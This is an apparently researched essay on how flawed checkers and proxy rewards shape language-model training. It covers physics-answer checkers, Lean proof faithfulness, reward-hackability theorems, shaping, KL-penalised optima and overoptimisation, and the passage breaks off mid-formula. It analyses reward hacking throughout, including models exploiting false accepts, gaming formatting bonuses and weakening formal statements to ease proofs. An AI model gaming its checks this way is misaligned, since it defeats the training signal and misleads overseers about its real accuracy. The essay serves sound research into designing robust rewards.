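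The charged ball starts the arc at speed √(gR). The electric force has horizontal and vertical components of mg each, and the ball moves a distance R in both directions. The field therefore does 2mgR of work and gravity does −mgR, so the final speed is √(3gR). One solution correctly canceled the vertical forces but left out the horizontal one, so it gave an unchanged speed of √(gR).

In Yang and colleagues' example checker, only the energy test would catch this error. The solution's later trajectory is consistent with its wrong speed, so it passes the consistency test. The perturbation test increases R by 10 per cent and checks that the speed grows with √R, so √(gR) passes that too.

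The energy test works because it is specific to the problem being solved. Yang and colleagues extracted 147 law templates from the reference solutions in PhysReason. An automated pipeline then chose the relevant laws and variables for each training problem, using its reference reasoning and answers. This cost only $5.35 for 1,080 problems, but each problem needed a worked solution because RLAWM relies on it to identify which quantities are conserved.

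The complete reward is

R = 0.4 R_M + 0.4 R_S + 0.2 R_A,

where R_A measures whether the final answers are right. This is a sum without gates. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.8, and a right one can earn as little as 0.2.

### Results and error rates

Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the average percentages of sub-questions answered correctly on 120 held-out PhysReason problems were:

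| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 |
| Final answer only | 32.8 |
| Language-model judge with the reference solution | 33.2 |
| Language-model judge without it | 37.1 |
| Modelling and answer | 44.0 |
| Solving and answer | 45.3 |
| All three | 47.9 |

Three runs with the full reward scored between 47.3 and 49.1, so the advantage is much larger than the variation between runs. The full reward also did best on a 4-billion-parameter model and on a model from another family. On 236 olympiad problems not used in training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.2 per cent after training with the full reward, compared with 6.2 per cent after training on final answers alone.

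The 15-point gap between the full reward and the answer-only reward comes partly from different fine-tuning data. RLAWM was fine-tuned on worked solutions rewritten in the modelling-and-solving format, while the other methods learned from the original text. Without prior fine-tuning, RLAWM scored 37.3, compared with 31.4 for the method whose judge saw the reference solution. This 5.9-point difference is the cleaner estimate of the reward's effect. The rewritten examples didn't help the judge-based method, which scored 32.9 with them, but Yang and colleagues report no answer-only run that used them.

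The checker provided a training signal in cases where the final answer did not. With the answer reward alone, all answers received the same reward in 29.9 per cent of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Adding the checker reduced this share to 9.3 per cent. When all the answers were wrong, 64.1 per cent still received a nonzero solving reward.

Its false-accept rate was 15.8 per cent and its false-reject rate was 4.9 per cent. The false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that ran successfully but failed every test. Another 5.4 per cent of the correct answers that ran lost part of the reward. Yang and colleagues don't say what the 15.8 per cent is a share of, so the two rates may not be comparable. Answers also failed for reasons unrelated to physics. About 19 per cent of all answers got a solving reward of zero, nearly always because the program crashed or its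 variable names didn't match.

### A resonance circuit and a sign convention

The most common false accept was a solution that passed every test but had an error in its last line. In one example, the task was to find the bandwidth of a circuit with a resistor R, an inductor L and a capacitor in series. The bandwidth is the difference between the two frequencies at which the circuit absorbs half its maximum power. The correct answer is R/L, but the model wrote R/(2L).

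With R = 10 ohms, L = 0.1 henries and a capacitor of 10 microfarads, the two frequencies are about 1,051 and 951 radians per second. The bandwidth is therefore 100 radians per second, but the model's formula gives 50. The model's program had calculated both frequencies and their difference correctly. The model made the mistake when it simplified the difference by hand, and the checker tested only the program's variables.

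To catch the error, the checker would have to substitute the numbers into the written formula and compare 50 with 100. The formula's units and trends are right, because an ohm divided by a henry is one per second with or without the factor of 2, and doubling R doubles the result either way. The invariants also hold, because they apply to the frequencies. In RLAWM, only the answer term penalises the mistake.

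The checker rejected a correct answer to a problem about a gas that goes through three stages of compression, expansion and cooling. The checker wrote the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q − W, where ΔU is the change in the gas's internal energy, Q is the heat it absorbs and W is the work it does on its surroundings. The model used the equally valid form ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on the gas.

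Suppose the gas absorbs 700 joules in the expansion and does 200 joules of work, so its energy rises by 500 joules. The model records W = −200 and adds it to the heat, correctly getting 700 − 200 = 500. The checker's equation subtracts W instead and gets 700 − (−200) = 900, so the test fails. Every answer was right, but the four of nine tests that used a work term failed, which cut the solving reward to 5/9, or 0.56.

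The low weight on the final answer makes such errors matter more. Suppose two answers to a three-part problem have equal modelling rewards, and R_A is the share of parts answered correctly. The first answer makes a mistake like the one in the circuit problem and gets two parts right. The second is correct but uses the unexpected sign convention. The first earns 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53 from the other two terms and the second earns 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42, so training would favour the wrong answer.

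### Why dense rewards helped here and hurt in *Physics-R1*

By the reasoning about gates, RLAWM should have done worse than *Physics-R1*, in which a wrong answer can earn at most 0.45 and can never outscore a right one. RLAWM most plausibly succeeded because the wrong answers it rewards are better. The circuit solution earned the full solving reward and would have been correct without one algebraic error, so making it more likely should also make a correct solution more likely. In the *Physics-R1* example, a well-formatted answer that was more than twice the correct value received the most credit.

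*Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests another physics reward that uses reference solutions. GPT-4o compares each solution with the reference and finds the first wrong step. A solution with n steps earns the number of that step divided by n + 1, so an eight-step solution gets 0.33 if its first error is at step 3 and 0.89 if it is at step 8. A model could raise this score by adding trivial steps at the beginning. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 44.8 to 64.4 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters. But the method also taught the model to revise its work using written feedback, and the paper doesn't compare it with reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

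Comparing RLAWM with *Physics-R1* can't settle the question because they differ in much more than their checks. RLAWM started from an "Instruct" model and fine-tuned it on worked solutions, while *Physics-R1* started from a "Thinking" model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. RLAWM trained on PhysReason problems and tested on others from the same set, whereas *Physics-R1* removed near-duplicates of PhysReason problems from its training data. *Physics-R1* also gave credit only when every part of a problem was right, while RLAWM counted each part separately. They also used different judges, and *Physics-R1* ran its dense reward only once.

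RLAWM's reward also contains information that an answer-only reward lacks, because its checks come from full solutions. The improvement could come from that information, regardless of how the checks are designed. Using a judge that saw the same solutions produced a much smaller gain, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same problems separately with each of three rewards: the answer alone, the answer plus credit for form, and the answer plus checks specific to the problem.

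### Checks that are sufficient or nearly so

For some tasks, a program can verify an answer almost perfectly with much less computation than it takes to find one. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known example in 1977. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Computing the product by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones, which takes about 3n².

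If C is correct, the two sides always agree, so there are no false rejects in exact arithmetic. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is a sum that includes that entry times r_j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two values of r_j can make the sum zero, so the test misses the error with probability at most ½. After k rounds with fresh vectors, the probability of missing it every time is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

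This bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that a model has learned to produce in training. Different rounds fail independently because the checker draws the vectors at random, which it must do after the model has answered. If the checker always used the vector (1, 0, …, 0), it would test only the first column of C, and a model could get full reward with every other column wrong.

A proof checker offers a similar guarantee for mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, a proof it accepts is a valid proof of the statement as written in Lean. However, that statement may not mean the same thing as the original problem.

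*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The first is faithful. The second omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false. The third reverses the quantifiers. The theorem requires a single point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y, but the third translation allows a different x for each y, so choosing x = y proves it immediately. Current translation systems accept all three as valid output, and a successful proof can't distinguish the first from the third.

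Other errors come from Lean's conventions. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that subtraction among them stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A problem that asks to prove that a − b is never negative becomes trivial if a and b are translated as natural numbers. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore gives translations of 227 textbook statements separate scores for compiling and for expressing the same claim as the original.

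The danger is greater when the model being trained also writes the formal statement, because it can make the proof easier by changing what it has to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) gives its model a list of forbidden moves, such as weakening the conclusion, adding an axiom, or choosing definitions that make the claim empty. According to its instructions, translation fails mainly by producing statements that compile and have proofs but are wrong or trivial. Setting the formal statement before training, and having a person check it, prevents the model from changing it.

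Translation can also introduce errors when a designer uses Lean to check a model's informal reasoning. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns an invalid inference into a true statement, so the proof checker accepts a step that the model got wrong. "Error induction" is the opposite, in which the translation turns a valid inference into a false statement and the checker rejects it.

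Comparing a final answer with a trusted reference avoids translating the reasoning but leaves it unchecked. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The shortcut that Prabhudesai and colleagues found, treating a block and a movable wedge as a single body, also gives the right number for some scenes. Rewarding these answers is fine if the designer wants only the number, but if the method should work on other problems, the checker has to test it on another problem. For example, crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

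## When raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward

Most of the checks described so far accept some wrong outputs, so a model can earn more proxy reward by producing more of them. Whether it also produces fewer correct outputs depends on the training run. But for almost any imperfect check, there is some policy with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another policy.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

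Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards by how they rank policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Such a pair is an inversion. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either reward doesn't count. A reward that gives every output 1 is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward, although it is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial. They call two rewards equivalent if both rank all the policies in the set in the same order, including ties.

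Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so the true reward doesn't fall even if the robot skips the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

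Rounding can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

### Three outputs and their mixtures

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose we use a check to grade a model's answer to a problem, and the answer can be right, wrong but passing, or failing. The true rewards for these three outcomes are (1, 0, 0), and the proxy rewards from the check are (1, 1, 0).

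There are three deterministic policies, each of which always gives the same output. "Always right" and "always wrong but passing" get the same proxy reward, and "always wrong but passing" and "always failing" get the same true reward. "Always right" beats "always failing" on both rewards, so the two rewards don't rank any pair of these policies in opposite orders.

Mixtures are different because raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) is right half the time and fails otherwise, so its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. A policy with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.3. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.4 and lowers the true reward by 0.2.

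The table shows what happens when only the proxy reward for the wrong but passing answer changes:

| Proxy rewards | Inversion among deterministic policies | Inversion among mixtures | Policies with the highest proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | No | No | Always right |
| (1, 0.45, 0) | No | Yes | Always right |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | Yes | Any policy that never fails the check |
| (1, 1.1, 0) | Yes | Yes | Always wrong but passing |

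A wrong answer could earn at most 0.45 from the dense reward in *Physics-R1*. With this proxy, the same move between mixtures still raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.57. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) finds a similar weakness in bonuses for correct formatting, which a model tends to exploit on problems that it rarely solves but whose answers it can easily format.

In the last row, the wrong answer gets the full reward plus a bonus of 0.1 that the right answer doesn't get. Any such bonus, however small, ranks "always wrong but passing" above "always right", so an inversion occurs even among the deterministic policies. A designer could cause this by accident, for example by adding a reward for brevity to a check that a short guess can pass.

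The last column shows how much the proxies differ even when all of them are hackable. A policy that is always right gets the highest possible proxy reward under the plain check, so training never has to sacrifice correct answers. With the bonus, a policy reaches the maximum only if none of its answers are correct.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The possible mixtures form a triangle with the three deterministic policies at its corners. Expected return is an average, so policies with equal true reward lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Where a line of one kind crosses a line of the other, the policies in one of the wedges between them have a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the policy at the crossing. In an equilateral triangle, the lines for the plain check cross at 60 degrees, so from any point inside the triangle, a third of the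 directions that raise the proxy reward lower the true reward.

Tasks with many steps have the same geometry in more dimensions. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with each visit at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

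where R is the reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. Return is linear in the visit counts, so policies with equal return lie on a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and all policies with similar enough action probabilities. Inside the open subset, the two rewards' hyperplanes through a policy must coincide, or the wedge between them would contain an inversion. The rewards therefore have the same ties in that region and, because returns are linear, in the rest of the set. Since there are no inversions, rewards with the same ties rank all the policies in the same order.

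The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best possible return contains an open subset. The set of policies that choose one action in each state at least 99 per cent of the time also contains one.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, and the proxy is a pass/fail check. On the set of all policies, a non-trivial check is hackable if it makes even one error, whether it accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one. A check that accepts one wrong output in ten and a check that accepts one in a billion are both hackable, so hackability is a poor measure of a check's quality.

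### Finite sets of policies

When a designer considers only a finite number of policies, the wedge may contain none of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial proxy is then unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first such tie reverses no ranking. Similarly, in the table, the proxy reward for the wrong answer ties with that for the right answer at 1 and overtakes it only above 1.

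*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs another condition. The original version required only that two policies have different visit counts. But if the set contains exactly two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a second reward can only rank them the same way (equivalent), the opposite way (hackable) or equally (trivial), so the proxy described in the theorem doesn't exist. The same is true whenever all the visit counts lie on one straight line. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that don't all lie on one line, such as three that form the corners of a triangle.

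Even when suitable proxies exist, a designer has little freedom to choose which distinctions between policies to ignore. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a designer can tie only two of the six pairs of policies without changing the rest of the ranking or making all four policies equal.

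### Gradients and learned world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a more general proof of the main theorem. At each policy, the gradient of a return is the direction in which changing the policy raises that return fastest. If the gradients of two returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout an open region, the two returns rank all policies in the same order. The agreement extends to policies outside the region because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere.

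This proof doesn't need the return to be linear, so it also covers errors in a world model, which predicts the next state after each action and can replace the real environment during training. If the reward is held fixed, the model and the environment produce an inversion on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same return. An inaccurate world model can therefore cause the problem even when the reward is accurate.

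The positive result about rewards on finite policy sets has no counterpart for world models. The paper constructs a task with three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible world model. All world models are therefore equivalent on this set, so none can be unexploitable without being equivalent.

The paper also limits how large an inversion can be. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most δ. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. A policy's returns in the model and in reality then differ by at most

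B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Two policies can't have an inversion in which the differences in proxy return and true return both exceed B. With δ = 0.01 and h = 10, B is 0.83, compared with a maximum return of 10. With h = 100, B is 49.7, compared with a maximum of 100. A 1 per cent error that is tolerable in a short task can therefore allow a large mistake in a long one.

### Additions that leave the ranking unchanged

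Designers often add rewards for progress because the main reward comes too late or too rarely. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If each step towards the goal also earns 3 points, a step forward gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1 point. Riding back and forth indefinitely then earns more than finishing.

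The slides also quote a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Charging 3 points for each step back solves the problem in Klassen's example. The round trip then costs 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalise this method, which is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

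γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum of shaping rewards over an episode, the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even if the potential is a poor guide to progress.

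Ng and colleagues also prove that potential-based additions are the only ones that are safe in every environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe too. Any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best in some environments, so the designer needs to know more about the environment to tell whether the change is safe.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses two common bonuses without this guarantee. An agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, but the bonus can still change which course of action scores best. A bonus at every step is more dangerous because it can favour longer episodes.

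*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward even when the proxy adds only a small repeated bonus. In its example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step at an intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate goal and never reaches the final one.

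### Shaping and answers scored at the end

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A potential could estimate the chance that the text will lead to a correct answer, so that tokens that raise it earn an immediate reward. But over the whole answer, the added rewards sum to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. *Length Value Model* (2026) derives the same result for a potential based on the expected number of remaining tokens.

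If a program scores only finished answers, the shaping adds only this constant to the reward. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

A bonus of 0.15 for units in the answer isn't potential-based, because some answers to the same prompt get it and others don't. Finished answers with units would need a potential of 0.15, but the potential of a finished answer must be zero. A potential-based version would add 0.15 when the first unit appears and subtract it at the end. This could help an algorithm that assigns credit token by token, but it wouldn't change a single score for the whole answer.

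Potential-based shaping therefore can't provide a signal when every answer in a GRPO group fails and the program scores only finished answers. A bonus that distinguishes between these answers always changes how the reward ranks policies. The theorem can't guarantee that such a bonus is safe, so designers who want one have to show that it helps on their task.

The guarantee also may not hold if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on an earlier proof that it still holds, while *Length Value Model* warns that it no longer applies directly. The potentials in the sum cancel only if each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added. If a neural network supplies the potentials and training updates it between the two steps, the algorithm has to save the old value and subtract that.

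### Rewards that omit something valuable

A check can also leave out something the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the omitted qualities compete for resources with the ones the proxy measures. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, but because space and attention are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

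Suppose the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The system starts with low values for these and high values for the other two. If it then raises the first two together at the expense of the others, the results are:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

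At first, raising the proxy also raises the true reward, because the system has too little revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, further increases in the proxy lower the true reward, which ends up below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted quality ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still give up some of that quality for more proxy utility. The damage depends on how low the minimum is. It is limited in the example because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero, but it can be arbitrarily large if the omitted qualities can fall without limit. The proof requires that moving too far in any direction makes a state impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when further increases in each quality add less value or require more resources.

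This result is stronger than hackability because optimising the proxy forces the true utility down. A check that accepts every correct answer doesn't create this conflict, since a model can pass it and still answer correctly. A length limit could create the conflict if it left too little room for both the text that earns a bonus and the text the model needs to solve the problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the system can keep the omitted qualities constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy also raises the true reward. Otherwise, the designer can keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever is currently most valuable per unit of resource. In the example, putting slightly more resources into revenue initially adds seven times as much value as putting them into diversity. The advantage disappears when all four qualities reach 5, so the designer should stop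 or change the proxy at that point. The second remedy works only if the system moves slowly enough for the designer to react and doesn't waste resources.

### What the theorems imply for a training run

Skalse and colleagues argue that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from their theorem, but the second doesn't, because the two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite order may be ones that training never visits. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings.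 Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of them.

Under the definition, a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward can also create an inversion, just as easily as the reverse. But training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy if the behaviour is complex. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

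The main theorem doesn't apply to the policies that a particular language model can represent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion two-token openings, and an arbitrary policy could have different next-token probabilities after each one. A model with 8 billion parameters can't adjust all of these independently, so its policies don't contain an open subset of all possible policies. But an inversion needs only two policies, and a flexible model can probably represent many pairs that produce one.

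The path training takes matters more. In the three-output example with a base policy of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), idealised training with a KL penalty keeps the ratio of right to wrong passing answers at three to one. As the penalty weakens, the policy therefore moves in a straight line towards (0.75, 0.25, 0). The true reward is three quarters of the proxy reward everywhere on this line, so the two rewards are equivalent there, although they are hackable on the whole triangle. Real training can leave the line, and the proxy reward does not penalise moving towards the wrong passing answers.

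A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a designer wants to know. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For the base policy above, the correlation is 0.8, yet the policies that maximise the proxy range from always right to always wrong. Even with this strong correlation, whether the true reward falls depends on which of these policies training approaches.

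If a check has no false rejects, the true reward falls during training only when false accepts rise by more than the proxy reward does. For example, if false accepts rise from 0 to 0.6 while the proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.3. False accepts didn't grow in Zhang's programming experiment, so a higher proxy reward meant more correct programs.

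## How much optimisation a proxy reward can bear

A hackable proxy reward can still improve a model if training doesn't move the model too far from its base policy. The safe distance depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges, how it misjudges them, and how often the base policy already produces them. This distance is easiest to calculate for training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy has an exact formula.

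### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single problem, this optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the training objective, E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to treat training as a search for π*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

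For any two outputs y and y′, Z cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)]/β).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the base policy.

Suppose 10 per cent of a base model's answers are right, 20 per cent are wrong but pass the check, and 70 per cent fail. With a 0/1 check and β = 0.5, both kinds of passing answer become e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely relative to failures. After rescaling, 25 per cent of answers are right, 51 per cent are wrong but pass, and 24 per cent fail. As β approaches zero, the failures disappear and accuracy approaches 33 per cent. It can't go higher, because only a third of the base model's passing answers were right.

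The result changes if wrong passing answers earn slightly more than right ones, as they might with a bonus for brevity. With an extra 0.2 for wrong passing answers, the optimum is:

| β | Accuracy, 0/1 check | Accuracy, with the extra 0.2 | Proxy reward, with the extra 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 10% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 15% | 1.16 |
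| 0.1 | 33% | 6% | 1.19 |

Accuracy now peaks at just over 20 per cent, near β = 0.42, and drops below the base model's 10 per cent once β is under about 0.13. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 it gains only 0.03 while accuracy falls by more than half, so someone watching the reward would probably conclude that training had levelled off.

### Where training departs from the optimum

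Training without the penalty doesn't preserve the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for the kind of simplified policy that Shang and colleagues used to study partial credit. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one therefore grows faster.

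In the example with the 0/1 check, both kinds of passing answer start with a = 0.7. The update is 0.07 for right answers and 0.14 for wrong ones that pass. In a numerical solution of the equation, accuracy rises from 10 to roughly 17 per cent, then falls back to about 10 per cent by the time 97 per cent of answers pass. This decline occurs even without a bonus. However, the calculation treats all right answers as one outcome and all wrong passing answers as another. If the wrong passing answers were many different texts, each rarer than the right answer, the same equation would favour the right answer.

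Sinha and colleagues observed this concentration in a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions, where the policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region. Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. When the reward comes from a flawed check, this helps only if few distinct wrong answers pass. If one right answer and one wrong answer passed, each would end with a probability of 50 per cent, but if three wrong answers passed, the right answer would end with only 25 per cent.

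GRPO also changes the effective strength of the penalty, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives the exact optimum of each round for 0/1 rewards, ignoring the limit on how much a token's probability can change. In the example, the standard deviation starts at 0.46, so β = 0.5 acts like 0.23. The first round then raises the pass rate to 97 per cent instead of 76. The ratio of right to wrong passing answers stays at one to two.

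That protection requires the rewards to be exactly equal. If wrong answers earn the extra 0.2, this difference accounts for nearly all the variance once almost every answer passes. Normalisation then enlarges the difference, as it does small bonuses in a group of wrong answers.

Some training methods, such as self-distillation, have a different optimum. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a sampled answer that passed the check, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) proves that this can make common answers more common relative to others that are equally correct. In a small test with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with any KL penalty kept both, while self-distillation settled on one at every penalty strength. A common wrong answer that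 passes the check would presumably become more common in the same way, since it would often serve as the example.

A stronger penalty doesn't always keep a run stable either. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a model into the phase where overoptimisation appears. Even with β raised to 0.1, performance became unstable after a brief improvement. The paper attributes this to the direction of the divergence, which averages over the current policy's answers. A policy can stop writing half of what the base policy would have written while adding only log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence, even if that half includes solutions it needs for other problems.

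### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimise a proxy without training. In best-of-n sampling, the base model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If no two answers tie, the selected answer's rank u, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), has density nuⁿ⁻¹, while a single answer's rank is uniform. The divergence from the base policy is therefore

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

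The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so each further unit takes nearly three times as many samples.

The formula overstates the divergence when answers tie, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a more accurate estimate for cases where single outputs have a sizeable probability. With a 0/1 check, nearly all answers tie. In the running example, the best of four answers passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent and is right 25 per cent of the time, almost the same as at β = 0.5. The true divergence is 0.45, while the formula gives 0.64. For any n, the true divergence is at most log(1/0.3) = 1.2.

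If wrong passing answers earn a bonus, the program picks one whenever the sample contains any. It picks a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no wrong one that passes, which has probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ. Accuracy peaks at 17 per cent for n = 3 or 4 and drops below 10 per cent from n = 9. A bonus of 0.001 would reduce accuracy as much as one of 0.2, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

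### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early measurements of how the true reward rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

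They described the gold score as a function of d = √KL, with coefficients a and c that depend on the proxy:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − c·d)
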